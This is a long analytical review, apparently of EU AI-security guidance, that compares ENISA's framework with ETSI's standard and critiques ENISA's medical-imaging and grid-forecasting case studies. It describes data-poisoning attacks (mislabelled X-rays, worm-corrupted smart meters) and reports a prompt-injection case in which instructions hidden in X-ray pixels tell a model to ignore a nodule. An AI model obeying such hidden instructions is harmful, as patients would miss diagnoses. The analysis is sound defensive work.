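Only one of the four instructions comes from the general security standards of ISO and NIST. Two come from research on machine learning, and the fourth has no stated method. A hospital that relied on ISO 27002 alone would be unlikely to learn how to look for poisoned examples, so something like Layer II is needed.

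The sceptic has a much stronger case about the 2021 study. Polemi and Praça add nothing to what it says on poisoning and leave out most of what a developer would need. ENISA also gives little guidance on who should apply each control. It specifies the life-cycle stage, which hints at who is responsible, but data scientists, outside suppliers and clinical staff may all be involved at the same stage.

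Poisoning also complicates the division of work. Security staff control access to the label database, data scientists can search for odd examples, and a radiologist is most likely to notice a wrong label. All three have to cooperate on a problem that the framework puts in Layer II. Polemi and Praça call for cooperation between disciplines, but only in general terms.

### The same advice as a list of duties

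Two and a half years later, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, covered many of the same topics in a very different form. The standard has 13 principles in five phases: secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Each principle has numbered provisions, which use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Even the requirements bind only those who choose to follow the standard or have agreed to do so.

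ETSI defines five roles:

- Developers create or adapt a model or system.
- System Operators build it into their own infrastructure or maintain it.
- Data Custodians control the permissions for data and look after its integrity.
- End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system.
- Affected Entities are other people and technologies, which may never interact with it. (ETSI describes them as "not directly affected", presumably meaning that the effects on them are indirect.)

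One organisation can have several roles. For the fracture tool, the supplier is the Developer and the hospital is the System Operator. The hospital would also be a Data Custodian if it supplied X-rays for training.

Six provisions mention poisoning or are closely related to it. ETSI leaves the assessment method to a companion specification, TS 104 216, but the provisions' wording already suggests what an assessor could ask to see.

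| Who acts | What they do | Strength | What an assessor could ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and System Operators | Analyse threats and manage risks, with poisoning among the attacks considered | "Shall" for the analysis, "should" for including poisoning | A threat analysis that covers poisoning |
| Developers, Data Custodians and System Operators | Check and sanitise data and inputs, and repeat this when they revise the model after feedback or continuous learning | "Shall" | Records of the checks for each revision |
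| Developers who let outsiders connect their own software to the model | Apply controls against attacks by that route, such as a limit on the rate of requests | "Shall" | The settings that enforce the limit |
| Developers | Document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it | "Shall" | The document |
| Developers | Include at least the source and the date and time of collection | "Should" | An entry for each source |
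| System Operators | Analyse logs for unexpected behaviour, including signs of poisoning | "Should" | Reports of log reviews |

The duty to document public data has a clear owner and leaves a document that anyone can inspect. ETSI reasons that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. Suppose a researcher announces that someone tampered with a public collection of X-rays during the first week of March. However carefully a supplier cleaned its data, it can find out whether it has the bad copy only if it recorded where and when it downloaded the images. None of the framework's four instructions on poisoning serves the same purpose.

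The provision covers only public data, however. If a hospital employee relabelled private training images, the supplier would have to rely on other requirements, such as protecting training data from unauthorised access and keeping an audit trail for datasets. ETSI also doesn't explain how to sanitise data or how thorough the check must be, so a supplier could run a crude filter, keep good records of it and plausibly claim to have met the requirement. ENISA's 2021 study is more useful to an engineer choosing a filter, while ETSI's standard is more useful to a manager responsible for ensuring that the choice is made.

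The standard would also help the hospital as a buyer. ETSI requires Developers and System Operators to investigate an external provider before working with it, and recommends that they make sure the provider follows the standard. System Operators must test a system before deploying it, with support from its Developers, who should share their own test results.

Polemi named the monitoring and enforcement of compliance as one of the framework's benefits, but the framework falls well short of this because it isn't something an auditor can check. It can still be worth reading as a guide, and it would be a little unfair to fault Polemi and Praça for not writing a standard, since ETSI had much more time and material.

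ETSI's standard also shows that a document can give people clear duties without the three layers. Like Polemi and Praça, ETSI treats AI security as part of cybersecurity, but it sorts the duties by phase and role. Securing the infrastructure is its sixth principle and falls under development, alongside asset inventories and supply chains. The standard has no separate part for particular sectors, so Layer III still serves a purpose that the standard doesn't, even though Layer III has little content.

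### Were new standards needed?

Polemi and Praça's statement that no new standards or laws were needed is easy to defend if it covers only the ordinary infrastructure around an AI system, but harder if it covers AI security as a whole.

Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023) had examined the question three months earlier in another ENISA report, *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*. They argued that AI is essentially software, so much of software security applies to it. General standards such as ISO 27001 and ISO 9001, which covers quality management, could therefore reduce some of the risks if organisations had guidance on applying them to AI. Polemi and Praça largely agree with them up to this point.

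But Bezombes and colleagues also found gaps in existing standards, which did not seem to cover the traceability of data and AI components, or ways to measure properties such as robustness. Standards were also lacking for the skills and tools of people who assess whether an AI system conforms to the rules. Filling some of these gaps might have to wait, because the research was not yet mature enough to standardise.

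Traceability is closely connected to poisoning. Bezombes and colleagues point out that training sets can be too large for anyone to check by hand, so developers need specific procedures for tracing data and controlling its quality. ETSI's requirement to record the origin of public training data partly meets this need. On this point, at least, a new standard added something that the existing ones apparently lacked, so the wider reading of Polemi and Praça's statement looks wrong.

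The other two gaps remain in the standard. ETSI requires Developers and System Operators to ensure that systems can withstand adversarial attacks, but it gives no measure of how well they do so. It recommends independent security testers with relevant technical skills but doesn't define those skills. An assessor may be able to confirm that a test took place and still have no agreed way to decide whether the result was good enough.

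The standard developed quickly once work began. ETSI (2025) had announced a forerunner that April, which broke the 13 principles into 72 items that an organisation could track. National standards bodies then approved the European version. Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* describes it as the first globally applicable European Standard focused on securing AI. Scott Cadzow, who wrote the March 2023 report with two others, chaired the ETSI committee responsible. In a statement that IoT Insider carried, he stressed the importance of "clear, practical guidance" that reflects the realities of deployment.

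National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it. Estonia's version took effect on 31 December 2025, and its entry in the EVS catalogue, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no linked EU directive or regulation. Following the standard may therefore not be enough to comply with the AI Act.

### What ENISA's advisers still wanted in 2025

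*On the role of ENISA in cybersecurity for AI* (Beltrán Pardo, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) sets out the non-binding opinion of ENISA's Advisory Group on what the agency should do next. The first guidance the group asks ENISA to publish is a practical guide to best practices for securing AI systems, which sounds very much like what Polemi and Praça set out to provide two years earlier.

Several other requests concern the step from general advice to action. Beltrán Pardo and colleagues wanted:

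- a toolbox for managing AI risks that works across the EU, with practical guidelines for providers;
- a simple worksheet for small firms, with the minimum steps to take when they adopt a system with an AI component;
- minimum security baselines for different kinds of AI system, organisation and application, with templates for finding gaps;
- measurable indicators of security, and benchmarks for comparing systems;
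- standard contract clauses on AI security and a process for verifying that suppliers comply;
- an open library of use cases that show how to manage risks and apply controls.

The worksheet addresses a weakness in the framework's main recommendation, which depends on an organisation already having security practices to build on. Beltrán Pardo and colleagues observe that small and medium-sized organisations often have neither an information security management system nor a risk policy. For a medical practice with six employees and no security staff, most of the work is in Layer I, where the framework provides little more than a long list of documents to read.

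The group also wanted detailed procedures for recovering AI systems after an attack, including how to retrain a model and make sure that no backdoor remains. These would help anyone who discovers poisoned data, because restoring a database from a backup doesn't repair a model that has already learned from the bad examples, and retraining on a backup that contains them will reproduce the problem. The framework's advice on poisoning covers only prevention.

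The advisers, though, accept much of the thinking behind the layers. Beltrán Pardo and colleagues write that AI systems have the same security issues as other IT systems, plus vulnerabilities of their own. They ask for baselines by field of application, which is close to what Layer III is meant to provide, and ENISA's two scenario studies could be the start of the library of use cases. They mostly want the framework's programme in a form that people can apply and check.

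The advisers refer to ENISA's 2020 report on threats to AI and its 2022 work on risk management, but never to the 2023 framework. This doesn't prove that the framework failed, since the AI Act had since become law and created new needs, and opinions of this kind tend to be long wish lists. But if the advisers had thought a practical guide already existed, they would most likely have asked ENISA to update it.

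In July 2026, ENISA issued initial recommendations for authorities, defenders and service providers on threats that move at machine speed (ENISA, 2026). The recommendations, which ENISA describes as "not an all-inclusive checklist", are about building the capacity to face fast attacks, which is a different task from securing a hospital's model.

### Evidence that anyone has used the framework

Polemi and Praça based their questionnaire to national authorities on the framework. Outside ENISA, the clearest documented use is in ETSI's standard. ETSI lists the framework among the standard's 25 informative references, which may help readers but are not required for conformance. The standard cites the framework under four of its 13 principles, those on designing for security, managing threats and risks, testing, and monitoring a system's behaviour.

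The framework is missing from some places where one might expect it. ETSI doesn't cite it under the principle on securing infrastructure, although Layer I is entirely about this, or under the principles that require training data to be sanitised and documented. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the standard to guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies and a code of practice from the British government, rather than to the framework.

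Most of the other evidence shows only that people noticed the framework. The law firm Reed Smith summarised it for its readers, and the European Commission presents it as a continuation of ENISA's earlier work on AI. Neither describes a hospital, supplier or authority that changed its security because of the framework. ETSI's citations are better evidence of influence, since they come from people who were writing requirements for others to follow. But the citations appear in long lists of references at the start of each principle, and ETSI does not show which provisions, if any, draw on the framework.

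## The medical imaging study: detecting osteoporosis from X-rays

ENISA's medical imaging study follows one AI system from start to finish, whereas Polemi and Praça describe threats and controls only in general terms. In the study, an invented radiology practice builds its own software to detect osteoporosis. The practice wants its radiologists to read each image faster and diagnose the disease more accurately. According to a Royal College of Radiologists report that ENISA cites, 230,000 patients of Britain's National Health Service waited more than a month for X-ray results in 2016, largely because the number of X-rays had grown while the number of radiologists had levelled off.

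### How the practice builds its model

The model is a convolutional neural network, which finds small patterns in an image and combines them into larger ones. Training one from scratch takes more images and computing power than most practices have. The practice therefore downloads a network that a large technology company has already trained on a huge public collection of pictures, and retrains only the last layers on its own X-rays. This is called *transfer learning*.

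The practice's radiologists first label X-rays of former patients as "osteoporosis" or "normal". Data scientists discard poor-quality images, shrink the rest to a uniform size and balance the two groups, if necessary by making altered copies of the osteoporosis images. They then randomly assign 80% of the images to training, 10% to validation (checking and tuning the model during development) and 10% to the final test, keeping the proportion of osteoporosis images the same in each part.

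The patient's age, sex and body mass index enter just before the last fully connected layer, which combines them with the patterns from the image. The network produces a raw score for each category, and a function called softmax turns the two scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If *a* is the score for osteoporosis and *b* the score for normal, the probability of osteoporosis is e^a / (e^a + e^b). For example, scores of 2 and 0 give about 88%.

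Data scientists judge the model by several measures but give most weight to *recall*, the share of diseased bones it detects. If 100 patients in the test have osteoporosis and the model flags 90 of them, its recall is 90%. Radiologists prefer a false alarm to a missed case, though ENISA adds that too many false alarms would be expensive.

The finished model runs on a rented cloud server, where the practice also keeps three databases:

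- labelled X-rays of former patients, for building the model;
- X-rays and details of new patients, with codes in place of names, for retraining it;
- complete patient files with names, in case a patient sues.

When the model's performance drops below a level that experts have set, the data scientists retrain it. The radiologist still makes every diagnosis.

### What the practice needs to protect

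ENISA adds traceability to the three classic aims of security and gives each aim one of four levels: low, moderate, high or critical.

| Aim | Level | What the level means | ENISA's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Low | The service must return within a few days | A radiologist can read the images without the model |
| Integrity | Critical | No degradation is acceptable at any time | Altered data could lead to a wrong diagnosis and the wrong treatment |
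| Confidentiality | Critical | Only a very limited number of people have access | The data are medical, and a leak could make a patient's illness public |
| Traceability | High | Every action has a date and a person who answers for it | The practice may have to show who did what, including in court |

The low level for availability later allows ENISA to accept controls that slow the system down or take it offline. That level depends on radiologists being able to manage without the model. But ENISA also warns of *automation bias*, in which a radiologist trusts the model too much and gradually loses skill, and the practice built the tool because its radiologists were short of time. An outage of several days could do much more harm in the system's fifth year than in its first month, so the practice should probably review the level periodically.

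### Thirteen threats and seven kinds of harm

Five of the 13 threats are security threats: compromise of the system's components, evasion, human error, data disclosure and poisoning. Examples of human error include a network administrator accidentally making a database public and a radiologist copying patient details into a text file because the official software is inconvenient.

An evasion attack, which adds misleading noise to an X-ray, first requires a conventional break-in to the scanner or the computer connected to it. This supports the framework's advice to secure the infrastructure first, at least in a system where outsiders can't submit their own images.

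The other eight threats concern privacy. ENISA derived most of them from GDPR principles, treating failure to respect a principle as a threat. They are unlawful processing, unfair processing, lack of transparency, use of data for another purpose, collecting too much data, inaccurate data, keeping data too long, and a training model that doesn't meet accepted standards. Most of these can happen without an attacker. For example, the practice might sell data to insurers, or use a model that detects osteoporosis better in men than in women. A radiologist might also let the model decide while patients believe an expert has examined their X-ray.

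ENISA rates seven kinds of harm by severity. Five are high: permanent physical injury, lawsuits, damage to the practice's reputation, phishing or targeted advertising, and lost opportunities such as a refused loan. The other two, feeling that one's privacy has been invaded and feeling that one's fundamental rights have been infringed, are moderate, and none is low or critical.

Some of these ratings are hard to defend. On ENISA's scale for harm to individuals, "high" means consequences that people should be able to overcome, though with real difficulty, while "critical" includes irreparable ones. A permanent injury seems to be critical, and it certainly shouldn't get the same rating as targeted advertising. ENISA argues that the harm is smaller because a radiologist makes the diagnosis. That makes an injury less likely, but it doesn't reduce the harm to a patient who does receive the wrong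 treatment.

ENISA has no scale for likelihood, so the practice can't give each threat a risk level and has no basis for deciding which controls to buy first.

### The 29 controls

ENISA labels 13 of its controls as privacy measures, nine as cybersecurity measures and seven as both. Grouping the controls by the kind of work involved makes it easier to see what the practice would have to do.

| Kind of work | Controls |
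|---|---|
| Whole project (4) | Security by design; privacy by design; documentation; staff training |
| Ordinary security (5) | Vulnerability checks and updates; encrypted transfer; access rights; authentication; logs and internal audits |
| Data protection and oversight (9) | Naming a data controller; checking data processors; privacy impact assessment; legitimate interest assessment; pseudonymisation; retention limits; justifying each data field; data minimisation; ethics committee and external audits |
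| Model and training data (11) | Adversarial examples; resilient model design; poisoning test; larger training set; data checks; reliable labelling; limiting information about the model; performance monitoring; accuracy criteria; realistic testing; bias checks |

The five ordinary security controls are the most concrete. The practice should encrypt images from the scanner to the model and the databases, for example with TLS 1.3, a current standard for secure connections. Data scientists and administrators who handle personal data should need more than a password to log in. Machines should also authenticate each other, so that the model server doesn't accept requests from a laptop disguised as the scanner. Each piece of equipment should sign its log entries with a secret key, which makes it hard to deny an action later, and a security team should watch the logs for unusual activity, such as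 a scanner making far too many requests.

The practice should also have its cloud provider fill in a security questionnaire, attach the answers to the contract and review them every year. Auditing a scanner would require specialists who can examine its electronics. This advice is useful, but almost none of it is specific to AI.

Among its data protection controls, ENISA suggests keeping training data for two years and patient files for 20. To pseudonymise the data, the medical practice replaces each name with a random number and keeps the list linking the two in a separate database. The practice also writes a legitimate interest assessment, in which it explains why it needs the data and weighs that need against patients' rights.

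The controls for the model are less reliable. One is *defensive distillation*, in which a second model learns to reproduce the probabilities of a first one. This is meant to make small changes to an image less likely to mislead the model. Another is adversarial training. ENISA claims that neither affects performance, which contradicts what Dede and colleagues had written about adversarial training in their report on cars. ENISA also wants an alert when a patient gets several "low probability scores". Taken literally, this would go off for healthy patients, whose probability of osteoporosis should be low. In a model with two categories, a doubtful result is a probability close to 50%.

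ENISA also says little about the risks of using a downloaded network. It promises to describe the security risks of transfer learning in detail, but gives them only one entry in its table of vulnerabilities, as a route for poisoning. None of the 29 controls is listed as addressing it. The practice could protect its own X-rays perfectly and still build on a network that somebody else had tampered with. ENISA does recommend keeping documents about the model secret so that attackers can't study it, but this is of limited use when anyone can download the original network.

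### Following one threat: the radiologist who mislabels images

Suppose the practice has 2,000 labelled X-rays, half of them showing osteoporosis, and one radiologist marks 50 diseased bones as normal, all from women. ENISA suggests that someone might do this out of prejudice against a group, out of fear of losing work to AI, or for payment from a competing practice. The vulnerability is the use of unreliable sources to label data. The possible results are injured patients, lawsuits and a ruined reputation, and ENISA rates all three as high.

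Nine controls list either poisoning or "label modification" among the threats they reduce. Most would do little here:

- Access rights and authentication keep outsiders away from the labels, but this radiologist has permission to change them.
- Encryption would carry the false labels safely to the database.
- The data checks look for images that differ too much from the normal ones. These X-rays are perfectly ordinary, and only their labels are wrong.
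- The poisoning test is STRIP, which would probably find nothing, because this attack has no hidden trigger.
- A larger training set would dilute the false labels, but if the same radiologist labels some of the new images, the number of false labels can grow too.

Security by design and staff training are too general to stop this attack. The remaining control is reliable labelling, for which ENISA wants trustworthy radiologists with an excellent record and enough time to label carefully. This should reduce honest mistakes, but a malicious radiologist may also have an excellent record. The control is also easy to miss, because ENISA counts label modification as a form of poisoning in its list of threats but treats it as a separate threat in its tables. A manager who looked up "poisoning" in the summary of controls wouldn't find the one about labelling.

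Testing the model may not reveal the attack either. A random split puts about five of the 50 false labels in the test set, where repeating the radiologist's error counts as a correct prediction. A bias check that compares results for men and women has the same weakness if it uses those labels.

Two measures look more promising, and ENISA mentions both elsewhere in the study. Under its requirement for accurate data, other practitioners should verify the labels, although none of the controls sets out a procedure for this. If two radiologists labelled every image independently, the attacker would need an accomplice. ENISA also suggests checking fairness by having another practice try the system on its own images, whose labels the attacker would never have touched. Signed logs would then help to find and remove everything the attacker had labelled.

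ENISA doesn't rate the risk that remains after the controls. With a second reader and outside test images, it would probably be small, and it would lie mainly in borderline cases, where sabotage is hard to tell from an honest difference of opinion. The second reader would take up radiologists' time, which the practice is short of. It is also unclear how often anyone attempts such an attack. Biasin, Kamenjašević and Ludvigsen, in *Cybersecurity of AI medical devices*, knew of no successful example, though they also report that experts widely regard poisoning as the most significant vulnerability of machine-learning systems.

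### Trade-offs between security, privacy and performance

ENISA describes the balance as an equation with three variables and identifies where they conflict, but it doesn't give them numerical values.

The clearest conflict is over the size of the training set. ENISA recommends collecting several years of images to dilute poisoned ones, but admits that this gives a thief more patient data to steal. The recommendation also conflicts with the two-year retention period, because a practice that followed both would have to delete the older images meant to protect the model. ENISA recognises this tension but doesn't resolve it. Realistic testing creates a similar problem, because it requires images from many patients and different scanners.

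Privacy measures can also hinder security work. Pseudonymised data slow down investigators who are trying to find out whose records an intruder saw. Security measures can also create privacy risks. Logs record what employees do, and the scripts that check training data have to handle patients' records, so both need protection.

Other controls affect performance. Security audits and updates can take the system offline for hours, which ENISA accepts because availability matters little in this scenario. It is more concerned that an update could make the model malfunction and give wrong results. Strict access rules could keep out people who need to fix a fault. If the practice can't justify collecting body mass index, it may have to leave it out, making the model less accurate.

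ENISA handles one of the trade-offs badly. Keeping the model's documentation secret may conflict with the GDPR's transparency principle, so ENISA proposes a separate document telling outsiders that the model doesn't directly use their data. But in this scenario the model does use patients' data, and the medical practice stores it for retraining. Giving patients this explanation would mislead them, which is a worse breach of transparency than keeping the documentation secret.

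### Inconsistencies that could mislead a reader

ENISA describes the historical images as anonymised in two places and as pseudonymised in others. The GDPR treats pseudonymised data as personal data but doesn't apply to properly anonymised data. The practice keeps a list that links random numbers to names, so its images are pseudonymised and the GDPR applies. A reader who relied on "anonymised" might conclude that the largest collection of X-rays in the project needed no legal basis or retention limit.

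The study is also unclear about when an organisation needs a data protection impact assessment, a formal analysis of a project's risks to people's personal data. Meeting one of nine criteria is enough according to the main text, but a footnote puts the minimum at two. The practice meets four (sensitive data, large scale, vulnerable people and new technology), so it needs the assessment either way. ENISA could arguably have counted a fifth, "evaluation or scoring", since the model gives every patient a probability. The discrepancy matters more to a reader whose project meets only one criterion.

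Consent is a third source of confusion. ENISA bases the use of patient data on the practice's legitimate interest, which doesn't depend on consent, but one of the controls permits only data that patients have clearly agreed to provide. ENISA notes that national health law may require consent anyway, but a receptionist would still need to know what to do when a patient refuses.

Two smaller slips suggest hasty editing. One passage describes the test images as a random tenth of the collection, while another describes them as the most recent tenth. The control on naming a data controller refers to "energy consumption anticipation", a phrase presumably left over from the electricity study.

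### What recent work in radiology adds

ENISA's model produces a single number. Radiologists now also have to consider systems that generate images and text, which can leak information or mislead in ways the 2023 study doesn't cover.

Some of the newer concerns also apply to the osteoporosis model. ENISA's examples of data disclosure involve stolen accounts, spyware and unprotected databases, but not a leak through the trained model itself. In *Medical Imaging AI Opens a Pandora’s Box of Privacy-Related Risks*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, the computer scientist Li Xiong explains that medical images can carry patient-specific information even without obvious identifiers. This weakens ENISA's pseudonymisation, which removes the name but leaves the image, age, sex and body mass index unchanged.

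In the same article, the radiologist Michail Klontzas recommends that institutions remove identifying features from both the images and the accompanying data, and examine every model for privacy risks before using it. Polemi and Praça recommend federated learning to protect against leaks, but attackers can sometimes still reconstruct information about the training data from the model updates that the hospitals exchange.

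Another option is *differential privacy*, which adds carefully measured noise so that no single patient has much influence on the model. ENISA doesn't include it among the 29 controls. The noise makes the model less accurate, and Xiong's comments suggest that radiologists should check for this loss in subtle findings, rare conditions and underrepresented groups, where an average accuracy figure can hide it.

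Generated images add further risks. AuntMinnieEurope's *ECR* reports on a session at the European Congress of Radiology in March 2026, where the radiologist Renato Cuocolo described several:

- A model might respond to a request for a brain scan of a 40-year-old with a certain tumour by producing a recognisable image of a real patient.
- A program that removes noise from scans might remove a small lesion as well.
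- An attacker might hide written instructions in the pixels of an X-ray, so that a model that reads both images and text obeys an order to ignore a nodule.

The last attack wouldn't work on ENISA's model, which can't follow written instructions. It would matter if the practice added a language model to draft its reports. In *Report highlights LLM cybersecurity threats*, Morton describes a journal report in which Tugba D'Antonoli and colleagues warn that attackers could use language models to infer sensitive patient information from training data.

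Cuocolo regards the radiologist as the last layer of security, provided they examine the original image as well as the AI's output. ENISA relies on the same safeguard when it argues that the radiologist reduces the harm. The safeguard would work quite well against an altered X-ray, because changes too small to see wouldn't hide the disease from a person. It works much less well if the radiologist looks at the probability first and only glances at the image.

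### How EU device rules treat such a tool

ENISA doesn't discuss the EU's 2017 Medical Devices Regulation, although software that estimates the probability of a disease would normally count as a medical device. The regulation contains little about cybersecurity. The software company ICS notes that the text never uses that word and refers only to "IT security", which has left manufacturers to rely mostly on official guidance.

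The AI Act adds more specific duties, but whether they apply to the practice depends on what it does with its tool. The Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of national representatives, explained the connection between the two laws in a non-binding document, MDCG (2025). A medical AI system is high-risk if the device rules require an outside assessor, known as a notified body, to examine it. Most such systems fall into classes that require this examination. If it meets certain conditions, a tool that a health institution makes and uses only on its own premises doesn't need the examination, so it isn't high-risk under the Act.

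The practice in ENISA's study builds the tool for its own use and may well qualify for the exemption, although ENISA presents the study as a closer look at high-risk systems. In a later study, ENISA reused the osteoporosis case but had the clinic sell the tool to other clinics. Only the clinic that sells the tool would clearly face the Act's cybersecurity requirements, even though the model, the X-rays and the harm from a missed diagnosis could be the same in both cases.

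Those requirements largely overlap with the framework's first two layers. According to MDCG, the manufacturer must protect AI-specific assets, such as training data and the trained model, and where appropriate the supporting infrastructure. It should also guard against data and model poisoning. These measures become part of the manufacturer's risk management and quality systems, so a notified body can check them, whereas nobody checks ENISA's 29 controls.

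A substantial modification to a high-risk device requires a new assessment, unless the manufacturer described the change beforehand and the assessor approved it. A clinic that sells its tool would be wise to have retraining approved in advance this way, since it may have to replace a poisoned model quickly.

None of these AI Act duties applies to medical devices yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the new start date as 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Commission proposed in December 2025 to exempt devices from most of the Act, but Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* reports that Parliament and Council rejected the proposal in May 2026. However, Germany's TÜV association warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that a parallel reform of the device rules could still remove medical products from the Act.

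That reform would also put cybersecurity explicitly into the device rules. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* describes draft duties to report severe cyber incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. The European Parliament was due to vote on the reform in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Proposes Simplifying the Rules* (2025) explains that the Commission's draft would also make the exemption for in-house devices more flexible. Voluntary advice like ENISA's could then matter more to a practice that builds a tool only for itself, because fewer binding rules might apply.

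## The electricity study: forecasting demand on the grid

ENISA's electricity study follows a national supplier that must decide each day how much power its conventional plants should produce the next. The supplier wants to rely on wind and sun as far as possible, but their output changes with the weather, and customers expect power at any hour. It therefore builds one model to predict the next day's renewable output and another to predict consumption. Staff compare the two predictions on a dashboard and plan enough conventional production to cover the difference. The models don't switch any plants on, and staff also use other figures, such as the minimum amount of energy they must produce.

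### Two models and where their data come from

The production model is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries information from earlier steps forward. It learns from past output, weather records and the technical characteristics of the solar panels and wind turbines. ENISA also wants the supplier to train it for extreme weather.

For consumption, ENISA chose a statistical model called SARIMAX, because demand follows regular patterns and a neural network would be harder to build and run. A much simplified version looks like this:

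tomorrow = c + a × today + b × same day last week + d × today's error + e × holiday

Here *today* is today's consumption, *today's error* is today's consumption minus the forecast for it, and *holiday* is 1 if tomorrow is a public holiday and 0 otherwise. Training sets the values of a, b, c, d and e. The full model has more terms, including some for population data.

The supplier trains on 70% of its data, uses 15% for tuning and keeps the most recent 15% for the final test. ENISA measures accuracy by the mean absolute error, the mean squared error and the root mean squared error. All three give the same result whether a forecast is too low or too high by a given amount. Since ENISA considers a power shortage the worst outcome, the supplier should also check whether its forecasts tend to be too low or too high.

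Smart meters in homes and businesses send their consumption readings along the power lines to a *concentrator*, a device in a local substation that adds up the readings from all the meters in an area. The concentrator passes the total to a *data lake*, a large central store on the supplier's premises. Weather, population and calendar data come from public services. A server runs the models on all these data and sends only the predictions to the dashboard.

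ENISA lists 12 assets besides the data, including the two models, the meters, the concentrator and the software libraries. Some are hard to protect. The meters are in customers' homes, where anyone can tamper with them unobserved, and the weather services belong to somebody else.

### What a wrong forecast does

Suppose, using invented numbers, that customers use 40,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) in one evening hour and renewable sources deliver 15,000 MWh. The supplier then needs the remaining 25,000 MWh from conventional plants.

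| Forecasts | Predicted demand (MWh) | Predicted renewables (MWh) | Planned conventional power (MWh) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 40,000 | 15,000 | 25,000 | Supply meets demand |
| Demand 5% too low | 38,000 | 15,000 | 23,000 | 2,000 MWh short |
| Demand 5% too high | 42,000 | 15,000 | 27,000 | 2,000 MWh wasted |
| Demand 5% too low, renewables 10% too high | 38,000 | 16,500 | 21,500 | 3,500 MWh short |

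The shortfall is the amount by which the supplier underestimates demand plus the amount by which it overestimates renewable output. The two errors can therefore cancel out or, as in the last row, add up.

A 5% error in forecasting demand, or 2,000 MWh, is 8% of the conventional power the supplier needs. On a windier evening, with 35,000 MWh from renewables, the same error would be 40% of the remaining 5,000 MWh. Forecasting errors therefore become harder to absorb as wind and sun supply more of the power.

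In ENISA's main example of poisoning, a worm (a program that spreads by itself between devices) infects smart meters and makes them report abnormal consumption. The model learns from these readings and overestimates demand, which wastes power. An attacker who wanted a shortage would have to make the meters underreport consumption, or make the next day look windier than it will be.

### Requirements and threats

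ENISA rates integrity as critical because false data could badly upset the balance between conventional and renewable production. It also rates confidentiality as critical, since individual readings show how people live. It rates the need for traceability as high, so the supplier must be able to attribute every action to a person. It rates the need for availability as low because the system could be down for half a week while staff went back to their old methods.

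ENISA also insists that the models must not perform badly even for a short time, although the system can be off for days. If a forecast is missing, staff know to use another method, but a wrong forecast may lead them to run too few plants.

Four of the ten threats are security threats: compromise of the system's components, poisoning, human error and data disclosure. The other six are privacy threats that the medical study also lists: unlawful processing, unfair processing, lack of transparency, use of data for another purpose, collecting too much data and keeping it too long. ENISA rates seven kinds of harm and links each to some of these threats.

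| Harm | Severity | Threats that ENISA links to it |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption of electricity production | High | Compromised components; poisoning |
| Damage to the supplier's reputation | High | Compromised components; data disclosure |
| Robbery, separation or divorce, job loss | High | Compromised components; unlawful processing |
| A changed electricity bill | High | Unfair processing |
| Phishing or targeted advertising | Moderate | Compromised components; unlawful processing; unfair processing |
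| A strong feeling that one's privacy has been invaded | Moderate | All six privacy threats |
| Loss of control over personal data | Moderate | Lack of transparency |

Hourly electricity readings show when a home is empty, which is why the forecasting study mentions robbery and divorce. A burglar could use the readings to choose when to break in, and a spouse or employer could use them to check whether somebody was home.

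The table is a poor guide to priorities. It omits human error, although ENISA explains elsewhere that an engineer who forwarded readings without adding them up could expose customers to several of the harms listed. It links data disclosure only to the supplier's reputation, although ENISA's account of disclosure includes robbery and job loss. A manager who relied on the table might conclude that a leak mainly hurts the company.

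The rating for disrupted production is also debatable. On ENISA's scale, "critical" means that a company can't carry out part of its business, with possible serious effects on safety. A national power shortage could fit that. ENISA reasons that the danger is smaller because the models only assist staff, so the rating depends on staff noticing when a forecast looks wrong.

### The 23 controls and their costs

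Seven of the controls are for cybersecurity, nine for privacy and seven for both. ENISA describes the drawbacks most of them would have for the supplier, and the following table groups these controls by their main drawback.

| Main cost | Controls |
|---|---|
| Less accurate forecasts (5) | Resilient model design; larger training set; reliable sources; consent for detailed data; justifying each data field |
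| Outages, delays or slower repairs (6) | Vulnerability checks and updates; data checks; access rights; authentication; limiting information about the model; logs and internal audits |
| Harder investigations after an attack (4) | Anonymisation; data minimisation; retention limits; privacy by design |
| Features the supplier may have to give up (2) | Security by design; privacy impact assessment |
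| Staff time (1) | Legitimate interest assessment |
| None (5) | Documentation; poisoning test; encrypted transfer; naming a data controller; staff training |

Several controls have a second cost, much as in the medical study: logs contain personal data, and updates can introduce errors.

The smart meters make routine security work harder. Checking them requires specialists, because each meter connects to a home's electrical system as well as to the network. There are also so many meters that ENISA expects them all to share one administrator account, with the password kept in a heavily protected gateway that only authorised teams can use. This is practical, but an attacker who obtained the password might be able to reach every meter in the country.

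### Keeping false data out

Six of the 23 controls deal only with poisoning. They look quite different when the attack is subtle, such as a worm that makes thousands of meters report 5% less electricity than their owners use.

The concentrator should check each reading before adding it to the total. ENISA suggests comparing it with the household's earlier readings, its contract and other customers. This would catch a home that suddenly appeared to use as much as a factory, but not a drop of 5%, which is well within normal variation. To compare a reading with earlier ones, the concentrator has to keep them, but ENISA wants it to delete individual readings after adding them up. ENISA doesn't explain how the supplier could do both. Later checks in the data lake can look for odd totals but can't single out a household.

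*Bagging* makes the consumption forecast more resilient by combining several models. The supplier could train five models, each on a different year of data, and average their predictions. If false data made one prediction 2,000 MWh too low, the average would be only 400 MWh too low. The models need separate years because the usual form of bagging, which draws each training set at random from all the data, would spread the false readings across most of them. ENISA admits that older years are less representative and make the forecast less accurate. Bagging also doesn't protect against false readings that all five models receive as input for tomorrow's forecast.

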